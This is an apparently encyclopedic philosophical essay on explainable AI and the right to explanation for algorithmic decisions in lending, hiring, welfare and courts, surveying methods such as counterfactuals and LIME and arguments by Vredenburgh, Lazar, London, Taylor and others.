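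Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals are uninformative in this sense if we know only that the model is a smooth function, and that Shapley values and Anchors are uninformative about decision trees in general. The methods become informative with suitable guarantees, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change or on how deep the tree is. A lender could also guarantee that an explanation holds for everyone close to the applicant. This standard is demanding, since even without such guarantees the applicant learns one combination that would have passed, though she can't safely conclude much about any other.

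### Models that people can read, and the insides of those they cannot

If explanations work best for simple models, a lender could use one in the first place. Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. An applicant who has the lender's formula can calculate every share and counterfactual in this example and choose for herself which one to act on.

In March 2026, the German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a new score that runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world. Consumers can calculate it themselves, as Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. According to PwC Legal, they need no statistical expertise to do so, because the points show how much each criterion counts.

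Some people were dissatisfied even though they could check the arithmetic. A report by Germany's federation of consumer organizations, vzbv (2026), describes people whose rating fell although their finances and payment habits had not changed. One of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified.

A readable score also explains only the decisions that rely on it. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that only about a quarter of the companies that had used its older industry scores had switched to the new one, and that SCHUFA expected about half of its customers to be using it by the end of 2026. In September, Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) summarized an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which found that SCHUFA was running further models alongside the new score, including a separate one for mortgages.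 ntv's *Bericht* (2026) called these scores "invisible". SCHUFA rejected the charge that it lacked transparency, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). Someone refused a mortgage might therefore calculate her published score correctly without knowing which score the bank had used.

Nobody can read a neural network in this way, so researchers have developed methods for studying what happens inside. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Artificial intelligence* describes one that traces a prediction backwards through the network, giving more credit to the neurons that contributed more, until each pixel of an image has a share of the credit. Later methods aim to show what individual neurons encode and what part they play in a decision. Applied to a lender's network, these methods might reveal that some neurons respond to spending patterns typical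 of one ethnic group, even though ethnicity is not an input.

That discovery would be valuable to an applicant from that group, but she is unlikely to make it herself. She would need access to the network and the skill to study it, and someone would have to work out what a finding about neurons meant for her own application. In 2026 these methods are probably more useful to auditors and engineers, who might act on her behalf.

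### Is the rule a good one?

All these methods give causal explanations of what a model does, but not normative explanations, which *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) calls justifications. The applicant may know that her four years in the job lowered her score by 2 points compared with the average, but she still does not know whether it is fair to hold this against someone whose last employer went out of business. To justify the rule, the lender would need evidence that people who have been in their jobs longer repay more often, and an argument that it is permissible to use this fact about them.

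The pass mark needs justifying too. If it were 50 instead of 60, the lender would have approved her, along with other people who are less likely to repay. Deciding how many good applicants to turn away to avoid a bad loan requires a value judgement, and no analysis of the formula can settle it. Huang and Grote treat justification as a question about using the model on everyone, and they think experts have to answer it through testing and audits. They think the applicant is entitled to an assurance that someone competent has done this work, but should not be expected to do it herself.

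### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The applicant might accept the lender's rule and still believe that the lender has misjudged her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines whether popular explanation methods could help her prove it. The paper judges decisions by the lender's own standards. A refusal is wrong in its strongest sense if she would have repaid. It is wrong in a weaker sense if her true chance of repaying, given the kinds of facts the lender considers, was above the lender's threshold. The lender knows neither and has to rely on a model's estimate and on records that may contain errors.

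Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can show at most that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case. This result comes from mathematical proofs rather than an experiment with real applicants, and the proofs test the methods generously by letting people combine explanations with correct rules of thumb.

One such rule of thumb is that nearly identical people should get the same decision. Suppose an applicant with four years in her job, a debt ratio of 30 percent and an income of 67,900 scores 59.95, and the lender refuses her. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have passed with an income of 68,000. If the rule of thumb is correct here, the lender is wrong either to refuse her or to accept an otherwise identical applicant who earns 68,000. The mistake may be accepting the second applicant, in which case the lender should refuse both.

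LIME can establish even less. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which seems the wrong way round. If it is, and LIME's imitation is close enough to the real model, the model's estimates must be off for someone similar to her, but the error may be too small to change anyone's decision. Anchors can reveal that some decision about applicants like her is wrong, but not that hers is. Most models make some mistakes, so this is a weak reason to overturn a particular refusal. And if the rule of thumb is mistaken, a conflict with it doesn't prove the model wrong. For example, a lender may rightly treat two otherwise identical people differently if one is 17 and the other 18.

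Freiesleben and colleagues expect the same limits to apply to methods that study the insides of neural networks, but they did not analyse those methods. They also set discrimination aside, so their result does not conflict with Huang and Grote's view that Kenji can use a counterfactual about race. He would be objecting to the grounds of the decision and would not have to show that he was the better candidate.

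They recommend other kinds of evidence instead, the simplest of which is a mistake in the lender's records. Suppose the lender has confused the applicant with someone of the same name, and her debt ratio is really 5 percent. Her correct score is 61, and a lender that trusts its own model has to approve her. A counterfactual about her debt ratio might have alerted her to the mistake by mentioning the false figure of 30 percent, but one about her income would not have. They therefore want people to see the data that a lender holds on them and to be able to run the model with different values.

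Another kind of evidence comes from training many models on the same data, varying only choices such as the random starting point. Suppose 70 of 100 equally good models refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. If she deserves the loan, 70 are wrong about her, and if she does not, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has an estimated chance of at least 30 percent of being wrong about her, provided that her data are correct. This minimum can never exceed 50 percent, so disagreement among the models can show that the refusal was close to arbitrary but not, by itself, that it was probably a mistake.

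Finally, the applicant may have relevant evidence that the model never considers, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that giving an ideal model additional information does not increase its mistakes on average. Real lenders have no ready-made way to score such a contract, so she would have to persuade a person. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that all this could be expensive for lenders and could expose trade secrets, but they question whether a lender should automate its decisions at all if it can't give people the means to contest them.

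### Six types of explanation

Much of what a refused applicant needs therefore lies outside the model. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a similarly broad view. Its guidance *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation, which the table applies to the loan example.

| Type | What the refused applicant might learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | How her income, time in the job and debts led to a score of 51, in plain language |
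| Responsibility | Who runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which figures the lender used about her, where they came from, and what data it used to build the model |
| Fairness | What the lender did to avoid bias, and whether it treated her like similar applicants |
| Safety and performance | What the lender did to make the scores accurate, reliable and secure |
| Impact | How the lender considered and monitors the effects of its decisions on her and on society |

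Only the rationale explanation is mainly about how the model reaches its outputs. The regulator also divides each type into process-based explanations, which show that an organization designed and ran its system responsibly, and outcome-based explanations, which deal with a particular decision. Not everyone needs all of them, so the regulator advises organizations to consider the setting and the audience, which may be the person affected, an auditor, or the staff member who has to pass the explanation on.

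If the lender has mixed up the applicant's debts with someone else's, she would find the false figure in the data explanation and learn from the responsibility explanation where to complain. With the rationale explanation as well, she could show that correcting the figure would raise her score from 51 to 61.

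## Why might respect for autonomy require an explanation?

A refused loan applicant would find all six types of explanation useful, but that does not mean the lender owes her any of them, because nobody has a duty to give people everything they would find useful. To show that decision subjects have a right to an explanation, we have to say what they lose without one and why that loss is serious enough to justify burdening decision-makers with explaining.

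Vredenburgh gives one of the most detailed arguments of this kind in *The Right to Explanation*. Other philosophers reach similar conclusions from different starting points, such as a person's need to plan her life or the public's need to keep power in check. The starting point affects what the explanation has to contain and who should receive it.

### What makes something a right

Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what individuals and institutions may do at their own discretion. Freedom of association, for example, gives people control over whom they meet and stops powerful people from interfering. Because such limits burden decision-makers and sometimes third parties, a proposed right must pass three tests. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose a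 tolerable burden, meaning one that nobody could reasonably reject. In practice, this involves comparing the complaints people would have without the right to those they would have with it.

She defends a claim right, which puts someone else under a duty. If applicants were merely free to ask for explanations, lenders could ignore their requests.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh wants to protect an interest in informed self-advocacy. She introduces it through Josef K., the protagonist of Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who wakes to find that he is under arrest. He never learns the charge or the rules of the court, and a year later he is executed. Since he did not know the rules, he could not have made sure he obeyed them. He cannot show that the court has misapplied them, and he has no say in what they should be.

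Informed self-advocacy consists of three abilities that Josef K. lacks, which Vredenburgh calls agency, accountability and representation. For the teachers in Washington, agency would have meant knowing what they could do to raise their scores. Accountability would have meant being able to show that a score was wrong or unfair. Representation would have meant having a say in how much test results should count. Agency also depends on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a job if you could lose it through a clerical error and do nothing about it.

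These abilities overlap with personal autonomy, but Vredenburgh bases their importance on the fairness and legitimacy of institutions. Her argument concerns hierarchies, in which some people have the authority to make rules for others and to penalize those who break them. People in a hierarchy also know different things. A welfare claimant, for example, may not know the rules, and the officials who write them may not know how claimants live. Hierarchies also produce much that people want, so Vredenburgh does not think that every difference in power justifies expensive protection. She confines her argument to hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, either because the institution can coerce them, as a court can, or because it distributes something they can hardly do without, such as work or credit. A state cannot legitimately punish people who had no opportunity to obey, and a competition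 for jobs is unfair if only some competitors know what the employer wants.

People need different information to exercise different abilities. To comment on a proposed rule, or to argue that someone has misapplied an existing one, they need a normative explanation that gives the rule and the main reasons for it. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission sought public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules. If it had only asked whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, many people would not have understood the question or known what to consider. This is why US agencies publish their reasons when they propose a rule.

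People need a causal explanation to plan ahead. Vredenburgh asks a lender for the relevant rules and for general facts about what causes the outcome it is looking for, such as what helps borrowers repay. She does not ask it to reconstruct how its model arrived at a particular refusal. One advantage of giving the causal facts along with the rules is that it discourages gaming. If universities know only that a ranking counts recreational facilities, they may build gyms without making students any better off. The causal facts would not be enough without the rules, because a lender's model may reward something that is correlated with repayment but does not cause it. If the model gives points for years in a job, a refused applicant needs to know that, whether or not staying in a job makes anyone more likely to repay.

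### Would evidence be enough?

A sceptic could accept all this and reply that people can challenge a decision with much less than an explanation. One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, complained of discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles such cases. Nobody had explained the rejections to Behm, but the little evidence he had was enough for a complaint.

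Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father and would not have known they had grounds to complain. She adds the example of employers who check applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant may find out that she was rejected because of her credit score. Unless she also learns that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, she is unlikely to realize that it may be a poor one.

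The credit example supports Vredenburgh's conclusion better than Behm's case does. Other people in his position lack legal expertise, and a free lawyer could have made the same complaint on the same evidence. Vredenburgh also points out that US discrimination law relies on statistical patterns. As a rule of thumb, regulators suspect a hiring procedure if it selects members of a protected group at 80 percent or less of the rate for the most successful group. The employer then has to justify the procedure. So evidence can be enough to start an inquiry, but someone has to hear the employer's reasons to settle it. This does not show that every rejected applicant should hear those reasons at the outset, and Vredenburgh leaves open how many decisions about jobs require an explanation.

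### Who pays for explanations?

Vredenburgh faces a dilemma about how detailed explanations should be. An explanation that anyone can follow may leave out what a person needs to challenge a decision, but a complete one may be useless to people who cannot afford an expert to interpret it. Institutions could tailor explanations to each person, but they would have to document every decision in detail and collect even more data about the people they deal with.

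She answers that institutions owe people only a high-level description of the rules and free help in using it. A bank could keep its complicated model and explain its decisions through simpler rules that approximate it. She takes existing law as evidence that this is affordable. Under official UK guidance, for example, employers should have clear disciplinary rules and record their reasons for any action they take.

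Caseworkers could provide some of the free help. When Indiana automated its decisions about who could receive welfare, claimants got notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". A state senator recalled that people could once call their caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing, but now had no one to call. Someone who handles many cases can also notice patterns that no single claimant could see. If several rejected applicants like Behm went to the same adviser, she might discover that they had all been rejected because of the same test.

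Vredenburgh also supports free help on grounds of personal autonomy. People have other things to do than study the institutions they depend on, and a right that helped only those who studied them would be a poor way to protect people's freedom.

Some systems may be impossible to describe both simply and accurately, and a misleading summary could leave people worse off by making them think they understand. For such systems, Vredenburgh thinks people have no right to an explanation if the stakes are low. If an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to learn how to comply. If it distributes important benefits among competitors, as employers do, she would accept vaguer explanations as long as they leave the competitors equally well informed. She counts credit as an entitlement, so lenders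 face a stricter standard than employers. But she thinks people need less detail about any one bank's model if different banks use different models, presumably because someone refused by one bank can try another.

### An error in the general rule

The best evidence that a high-level rule can be enough comes from Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, which Lazar (2022) describes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. The government used an automated system to identify people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. The system sent thousands of debt notices, and its errors disproportionately affected the people who could least afford them.

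What people could claim depended on their income in each fortnight, but the system took their income for the whole year and spread it evenly. Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. Her annual income is 13 × 2,000 = 26,000 dollars. Divided by the 26 fortnights in a year, that comes to 1,000, so the system treats her as earning 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. (Vredenburgh gives the divisor as 24, which would make the figure about 1,083.)

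During the 13 fortnights without work, she truthfully reported no income and received benefits. Suppose that the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and that claimants lose 50 cents for every dollar they earn above 200. On an averaged income of 1,000 dollars, she would lose 400 dollars of benefit. The system therefore calculates that the government overpaid her by 400 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for 5,200 dollars, although she owes nothing.

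Once she knows that the system averages annual income, she can use her payslips to show that the notice is wrong, even if she never sees the code or learns why the system selected her. According to Vredenburgh, public awareness campaigns that explained the method enabled people to correct such mistakes. A normative explanation would have been even more revealing, because averaging is reasonable only for people with steady earnings, and many benefit claimants have seasonal or insecure work.

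This case was unusually easy, though, because the rule takes one sentence to state and the claimant already has the records that prove it wrong. A summary of the value-added model would have helped Sarah Wysocki much less, because the flaw she suspected was in her pupils' earlier test papers. A summary of a learned model with thousands of inputs might leave out the pattern that caused a mistake.

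### Planning a life around an unknown rule

Vaassen (2022) argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opacity can be a problem even when a system makes no mistakes. He imagines GOV-1, a program that uses a questionnaire to decide who gets every government job. It chooses better candidates than any committee or rival program could. It is fair, people trust it, and rejected applicants can have their applications reconsidered without AI. Its only flaw is that applicants don't know how it weighs their answers. A student who wants to work for the government therefore cannot tell whether to concentrate on her grades or on getting into an exchange programme, or whether it was a mistake to leave the student union to take an extra mathematics course. She also cannot sensibly weigh this career against learning the sitar, keeping up with friends or starting a family.

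Vaassen calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. A factor causally explains an outcome if changing it while leaving the other causes alone changes the outcome or its probability. So by definition, a person to whom GOV-1 is opaque does not know how to influence its decisions. Vaassen thinks this also makes her less responsible for how her life turns out. He found that writers on explainable AI had largely overlooked the problem. One review of more than 100 texts listed 28 things that people want from explainable AI, but did not mention the ability of people to influence the decisions made about them.

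The student needs this information years before anyone makes a decision about her, and she could use it even if nobody justified the criteria. This makes Vaassen's argument less demanding than Vredenburgh's. He asks only for patterns that hold across many applicants and circumstances. The student needs to know if it is almost impossible to get a job without a degree, but she doesn't need to know that a Twitter name without numerals raises the chances of one small group by 0.02 percent. As with counterfactual explanations, researchers may be able to find these patterns without access to the program's inner workings.

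Publishing the factors that help applicants get a job would have drawbacks, as Vaassen admits. If it helps to have attended an expensive private university, saying so could increase the advantage of those who can afford one. If it helps to have belonged to a debating club, students may join just to get a job, and membership will no longer be a reliable sign of skill. Experts who must explain their decisions to outsiders may also stop relying on good reasons that outsiders would not understand. In Vaassen's argument, transparency matters only as a means to autonomy, so drawbacks like these could sometimes outweigh its value.

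GOV-1 does show that people can lose something even when a system is accurate and fair. How much they lose depends on their alternatives. GOV-1 controls every job in government, but a student who could apply to dozens of employers with different criteria would lose far less by not understanding how one of them chooses.

### Understanding what cannot be changed

Rubel, Castro and Pham write in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other* that a person may have a claim to an explanation even when it comes too late to help with any plan. They discuss two Americans who suffered because of faulty background checks.

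Catherine Taylor of Arkansas failed to get a job at the Red Cross because the company ChoicePoint had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois. The Illinois woman faced a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine. ChoicePoint had enough information to tell them apart, including the Arkansas woman's address and Social Security number, but had not designed its "instant" reports to use it. The company said it could not change the sources of its data. The Arkansas woman later found at least ten other companies supplying inaccurate reports about her.

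Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The manager of her apartment complex checked him with a program called CrimSAFE, which reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record but did not give the date, nature or outcome of any charge. The manager turned him down, although he had never been convicted of a crime.

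Rubel and his co-authors distinguish two abilities that information supports. The first, practical agency, is the ability to act effectively according to one's own values. They think people have a claim to information about a system that has restricted their practical agency and seriously affected their lives, if the information would help them correct or reduce its effects. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors, or if it purports to judge people on things they are responsible for, such as crimes. Catherine Taylor could have used information about ChoicePoint's methods to warn an employer in advance or supply a better report of her own. She also had a claim to have the false data corrected, because knowing about an error is little use if nobody will fix it.

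Cognitive agency is the ability to decide what to believe and feel about one's own situation. Arroyo discovered the reason for the refusal too late to do anything useful about it, but she could still want to know whether to blame the manager, the company or bad luck. Rubel and colleagues compare keeping people in ignorance with telling them a kind lie, which can prevent them from understanding their own lives even if it does not change what they do. Cognitive agency usually requires less technical detail than practical agency. Arroyo needed to know that an automated system had made the assessment, what its main limitations were, and that it had ignored her son's condition.

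Both claims are defeasible, meaning that other considerations can override them. This makes them easier to defend than an absolute right, but they don't specify how much trouble a company has to take. The claim based on cognitive agency can be quite modest. In Wisconsin, a defendant, Loomis, objected that a court had sentenced him with the help of COMPAS, a commercial program whose method for predicting reoffending was secret. Rubel and colleagues think he had a claim to know that his data were accurate, that the program was valid for his case and why it gave him his score. His lawyers would have used much of this information. But Rubel and colleagues also think that the courts respected his cognitive agency, because the sentencing court gave its own reasons for the sentence. That is convincing only if those reasons, and not the score, determined the sentence.

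Some philosophers appeal instead to deliberative agency, the ability to form judgements and plans for reasons of one's own. A patient who does not know why her doctor recommends surgery, or how likely she is to recover, is in a poor position to decide whether to have it. On this view, she has a right to the information if it is important to her central goals and someone else is responsible for providing it. This right applies whether the recommendation came mainly from a doctor or a program. She needs the reasons for the recommendation, and a technical account of how a program processed her scan could leave her as uninformed as no explanation would.

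This argument does not depend on hierarchies, so it covers more cases than Vredenburgh's, perhaps too many. Someone whose partner leaves without saying why may lack information that matters greatly to her plans and that only the partner can supply. Telling her would be kind, but it is doubtful that she has a right to know.

### Answering to the public

Lazar thinks that institutions owe explanations primarily to the political community, and not just to the people they make decisions about. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Government agencies and online platforms use AI to exercise this kind of power, often by making and enforcing rules. Lazar argues that even if they use it for good ends, they must follow proper procedures and have the right to use it. In his view, that right comes from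 democratic authorization.

He adds a publicity requirement, under which any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether those in power meet these conditions. Suppose a town uses a computer to select 100 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record of their names. If one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the passer-by cannot tell whether the constable is genuine. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. Similarly, people cannot properly authorize an agency to govern them by rules they cannot discover.

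To meet this requirement, an agency must disclose which rules its system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who was responsible for its design. In the Australian case, an explanation revealed that the system "applied rules it had no business applying". This concerned every citizen, including those who had never claimed a benefit.

Lazar describes his argument as complementary to Vredenburgh's, but it has different practical consequences. On his account, officials must be able to explain individual decisions if called on, but they need not explain every one, and it may be enough to explain how the system works as a whole. A claimant who wants to know why she received a debt notice might therefore get less from Lazar's duty than from Vredenburgh's right. On the other hand, the public has a complaint if an agency reaches the correct decision about her without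 the authority to make it, even though she may have no complaint herself.

Lazar also considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation, since patients reasonably prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain. He replies that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. Medicine is also a special case, because trials can show whether a treatment works, and patients usually have reason to trust doctors whose interests are aligned with theirs. Both conditions may fail when a court uses AI. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he would be rearrested, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

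### Services people can leave

Most of these arguments exclude trivial uses of algorithms. Rubel and colleagues say that Spotify's music recommendations and Google Maps' routes do not restrict anyone's practical agency, and they regard insurance rates and airline prices as borderline. Vredenburgh's argument has a similar result because it applies only to institutions that people cannot avoid, and people can cancel a music service they dislike.

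Whether a choice is voluntary is harder to judge when many institutions use the same system. None of the employers that rejected Behm had forced him to apply, and he could have avoided any one of them. But if most local employers used the same personality test, he could not have avoided the test without giving up on that kind of work. Anyone making an argument like Vredenburgh's should therefore consider whether people can avoid the rule, as well as whether they can avoid a particular company. A driver is in a similar position if their platform automatically removes workers with low ratings and there is no other platform to work for.

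Large online services raise another difficulty, because each decision may matter very little to the person it is about. Lazar notes that whether a platform promotes one person's post is usually a minor matter, but its decisions about everyone's posts can affect how well a democracy functions. Rubel and colleagues describe research by Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google searches for names associated with Black people were more likely to produce advertisements suggesting an arrest record, whether or not the person had one. White users had little personal stake in this, but as citizens they still had an interest in knowing about it. A service that people can leave may therefore owe the public an account of how it works, even if it does not owe each user an explanation of each result.

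### When opacity might be justified

The arguments so far allow exceptions. Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, agrees that opacity erodes personal autonomy, but denies that leaving a decision unexplained is therefore always wrong. Lara is responding to people who regard unexplained decisions as an attack on human dignity. On their view, it is hard to justify such decisions by any gain in efficiency.

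Concern for autonomy can itself count in favour of an opaque system. Suppose a lender's readable formula refuses 100 people who would have repaid, and an opaque model would refuse only 60 such people. If the lender switches, 40 more people get loans that they might use to study or start a business, which gives them more control over their lives. But the other 60, along with everyone the lender rightly refuses, no longer know why they were refused. Vredenburgh would judge the arrangement by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, not by how many people gain or lose. The lender would have a better case if it at least let people check their data and ask for a human review.

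Cordasco and Véliz raise a more specific objection to Vredenburgh in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They argue that an explanation can serve self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. These requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended" settings, where decision-makers cannot set the criteria for a good decision in advance and have to discover them.

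Imagine a committee choosing the head of a new laboratory. Its members may realize only during the interviews that they need someone good at settling disputes, and they may recognize such a person without being able to prove it. If they had to give detailed reasons that an outsider could check, they might fall back on counting publications and make a worse choice. Cordasco and Véliz think that AI systems face a similar trade-off. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to detailed explanations, although legality, fairness or trust may sometimes require them. *No right to an explanation* goes further and denies that there is such a right in most cases.

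Vredenburgh has a good reply where the stakes are highest. A welfare agency should not work out the criteria for a debt as it goes along, nor should a criminal court work out what counts as a crime that way. People need to know these things in advance, and a decision cannot be accurate until someone has set the criteria for it. Open-ended judgement is more legitimate in hiring, where Vredenburgh already accepts vaguer explanations. A hiring committee could truthfully tell a rejected candidate that it wanted someone good at settling disputes, without having to prove that it had ranked everyone correctly.

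But vaguer explanations are also less useful. If the committee's stated reason is only roughly what persuaded it, the candidate may spend a year improving the wrong skill. Credit is a difficult case because it is only partly open-ended. Lenders know they want borrowers who will repay, but they use models to discover which facts predict repayment. Here Vredenburgh may have to accept either a less accurate model or a less helpful explanation.

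She values informed self-advocacy because she thinks institutions cannot be fair or legitimate without it, so her grounds partly overlap with those that Cordasco and Véliz prefer. Their views would diverge if an institution could show that it was fair in some other way. Suppose auditors establish that a bank's opaque model is lawful, unbiased and rarely wrong. Legality, fairness and trust might then require nothing more of the bank, but a refused applicant would still not know how to get a loan next year.

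## Why do some philosophers deny that an explanation is owed?

Most philosophers who deny a right to explanation accept that an applicant loses something when a well-audited bank refuses her a loan without explaining why. Some argue that the bank has met its obligations in another way, others that the explanation she wants does not exist, and others that a human loan officer would not have given her one either. These arguments are separate, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

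### Reliability in place of reasons

The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should treat opaque programs much as they treat drugs that work for unknown reasons. Doctors gave people aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure even now why lithium steadies mood. *Accuracy is not all you need!* sets out London's reasoning before Buijsman (2026) replies to it. London reasons that medicine has often lacked a theory of why a treatment works, and people are imperfect at explaining their own decisions, so it would be odd to demand more of a program. Doctors also have a duty to prevent harm, and a hospital that chose a readable program over a more accurate opaque one would leave some diseases undiagnosed and send some patients for unnecessary tests.

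London limits this conclusion to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. That makes it hard to extend to a welfare agency, because people wrote the conditions for receiving a benefit and the agency should know them. A lender is in between, because it sets its own pass mark but may know little about why some borrowers repay and others do not.

The comparison with drugs also makes many programs seem better tested than they are. Drugs usually go through trials, whereas the evidence for a program is often its score on past records, and that score would probably not have revealed the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma. London could reply that hospitals should run trials of programs too. That seems right, but a court or an employer would find it much harder to run one.

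Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of knowledge that supports London's conclusion. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. People were right to trust their eyesight long before anyone understood the retina. On Durán and Jongsma's version, computational reliabilism, a doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose a program recommends if the program is reliable. They say the theory deals with opacity in an unusual way, because "it makes no attempts to solve it".

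A program needs more than a high test score to be reliable in their sense. Its developers and users also need what Durán calls reliability indicators, which include formal methods, expert competence and the research practices of the field. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test but would still fail the standard, because expert knowledge suggests that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

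This standard is better than accuracy alone, but it brings back some of the need for explanation. Experts can dismiss the face program because they know what goes into it. In the pneumonia case, the inputs were all reasonable to use, so experts would have had to find out how the model used them before they could dismiss it.

Durán and Jongsma also accept that an algorithm's reliability gives a doctor grounds to believe its output, but not sufficient grounds to act on it. For example, a dose may be the best one for shrinking a tumour, but the patient may prefer a gentler treatment and more time at home. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear such algorithms.

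In a 2020 article, Maya Krishnan examines three reasons for wanting explanations. The first is that decision-makers may need them to justify their decisions. Buijsman reports that she gives the reliabilist's answer to this. The second is the common fear that opacity hides discrimination, but Krishnan thinks that the distribution of outcomes is enough to detect it. If a program shortlists 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally qualified women, the employer can see the problem without knowing how the program works, and developers have ways of reducing such gaps that do not require understanding the model. The third is that people have to reconcile the program's output with their own judgement when the two conflict. Krishnan suggests that they only need to know which features the program used. A radiologist who knows that it used only the scan can give extra weight to what the patient told her.

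Krishnan's answer about discrimination works well for groups but less well for individuals. A woman the program rejected learns that it tends to disadvantage women, but not whether she would have made the shortlist without that bias.

Buijsman thinks that all these writers rely on John Rawls's idea that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial. Courts make mistakes, but a verdict is justified if the court consistently applied a procedure that usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. But trials are an awkward model for defenders of opacity, because defendants can present evidence and higher courts can check what lower courts did. Some critics of Rawls's idea add that a defendant should have a chance to be heard even if the court would have reached the right verdict without hearing her.

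Buijsman's main reply is that even if only outcomes matter, a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Suppose a program correctly diagnoses 90 of 100 patients as either ill or healthy, a doctor working alone correctly diagnoses 80, and their mistakes are independent. On average, both diagnose 72 patients correctly and two incorrectly. They disagree on the other 26, where the program is right in 18 cases and the doctor in eight. The number of patients she ultimately diagnoses correctly depends on whose diagnosis she follows in those 26 cases.

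| What the doctor does when they disagree | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keeps to her own view | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 85 |
| Always follows the program | 90 |
| Always picks whichever is right | 98 |

So if explanations help the doctor tell the 18 cases from the eight, even someone who cares only about patients' health has a reason to want them. The hospital could instead instruct her always to follow the program, but then she would no longer be checking it. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better decisions in practice, despite the difficulties of working with it, no one can object to it on the basis of outcomes alone. Only experiments can show whether explanations help doctors choose well.

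### Asking a machine for its reasons

Another reason the bank might tell the applicant nothing is that nobody has the explanation she wants. Suppose the bank says that it refused her because her loan history was short, and that it would have approved her if her history were longer. Taylor points out that she could reasonably ask why loan history counts. A long history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might merely correlate with wealth, in which case the bank is favouring people who already have money.

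Taylor gives a similar example about YouTube. A viewer asks why the site has suggested a video about a conspiracy theory, and learns that it resembles videos he has already watched. If he then learns that the similarity matters because people who watch conspiracy videos are more likely than others to binge, he may feel exploited, even though the first explanation was true. People often need to know why a factor matters before they can judge whether a practice is fair or harms society.

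Taylor therefore raises three difficulties for a right to explanation. With complex models, it is uncertain whether anyone can reliably identify the factors that made a difference. Even if an ideally intelligent being could identify them, that would not help, because explanations are meant for actual people to use.

The second difficulty is that a program does not have reasons in the way that a person does. Taylor compares asking a program for its reasons to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. Müller similarly thinks that we could expect an AI system to explain its own reasoning only if it had a far more serious moral autonomy than people currently attribute to such systems.

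Taylor's third difficulty with a right to an explanation is the burden it would place on institutions. Banks, schools, hospitals and police forces would have to open their decisions to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. Taylor does not think this refutes the right, since justice may require such an overhaul, but it means the case for the right has to be very strong.

Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes rather than by what happens inside the system. If a system consistently favours the rich or holds back social mobility, that is reason enough for a political response. She models this approach on the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on the hostility women face rather than on what goes on in misogynists' minds. In both cases, she thinks, people can object to what is being done to them without first establishing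 a motive.

Taylor acknowledges that she has not shown how well information about outcomes would protect autonomy. Such information might protect it better than one would expect. If Vaassen's imaginary government published its hiring figures, a student could see that GOV-1 gave jobs to 30 percent of applicants with a degree and 1 percent of those without. The student would still have to guess whether the program selected for the degree itself or for something else that graduates tended to have.

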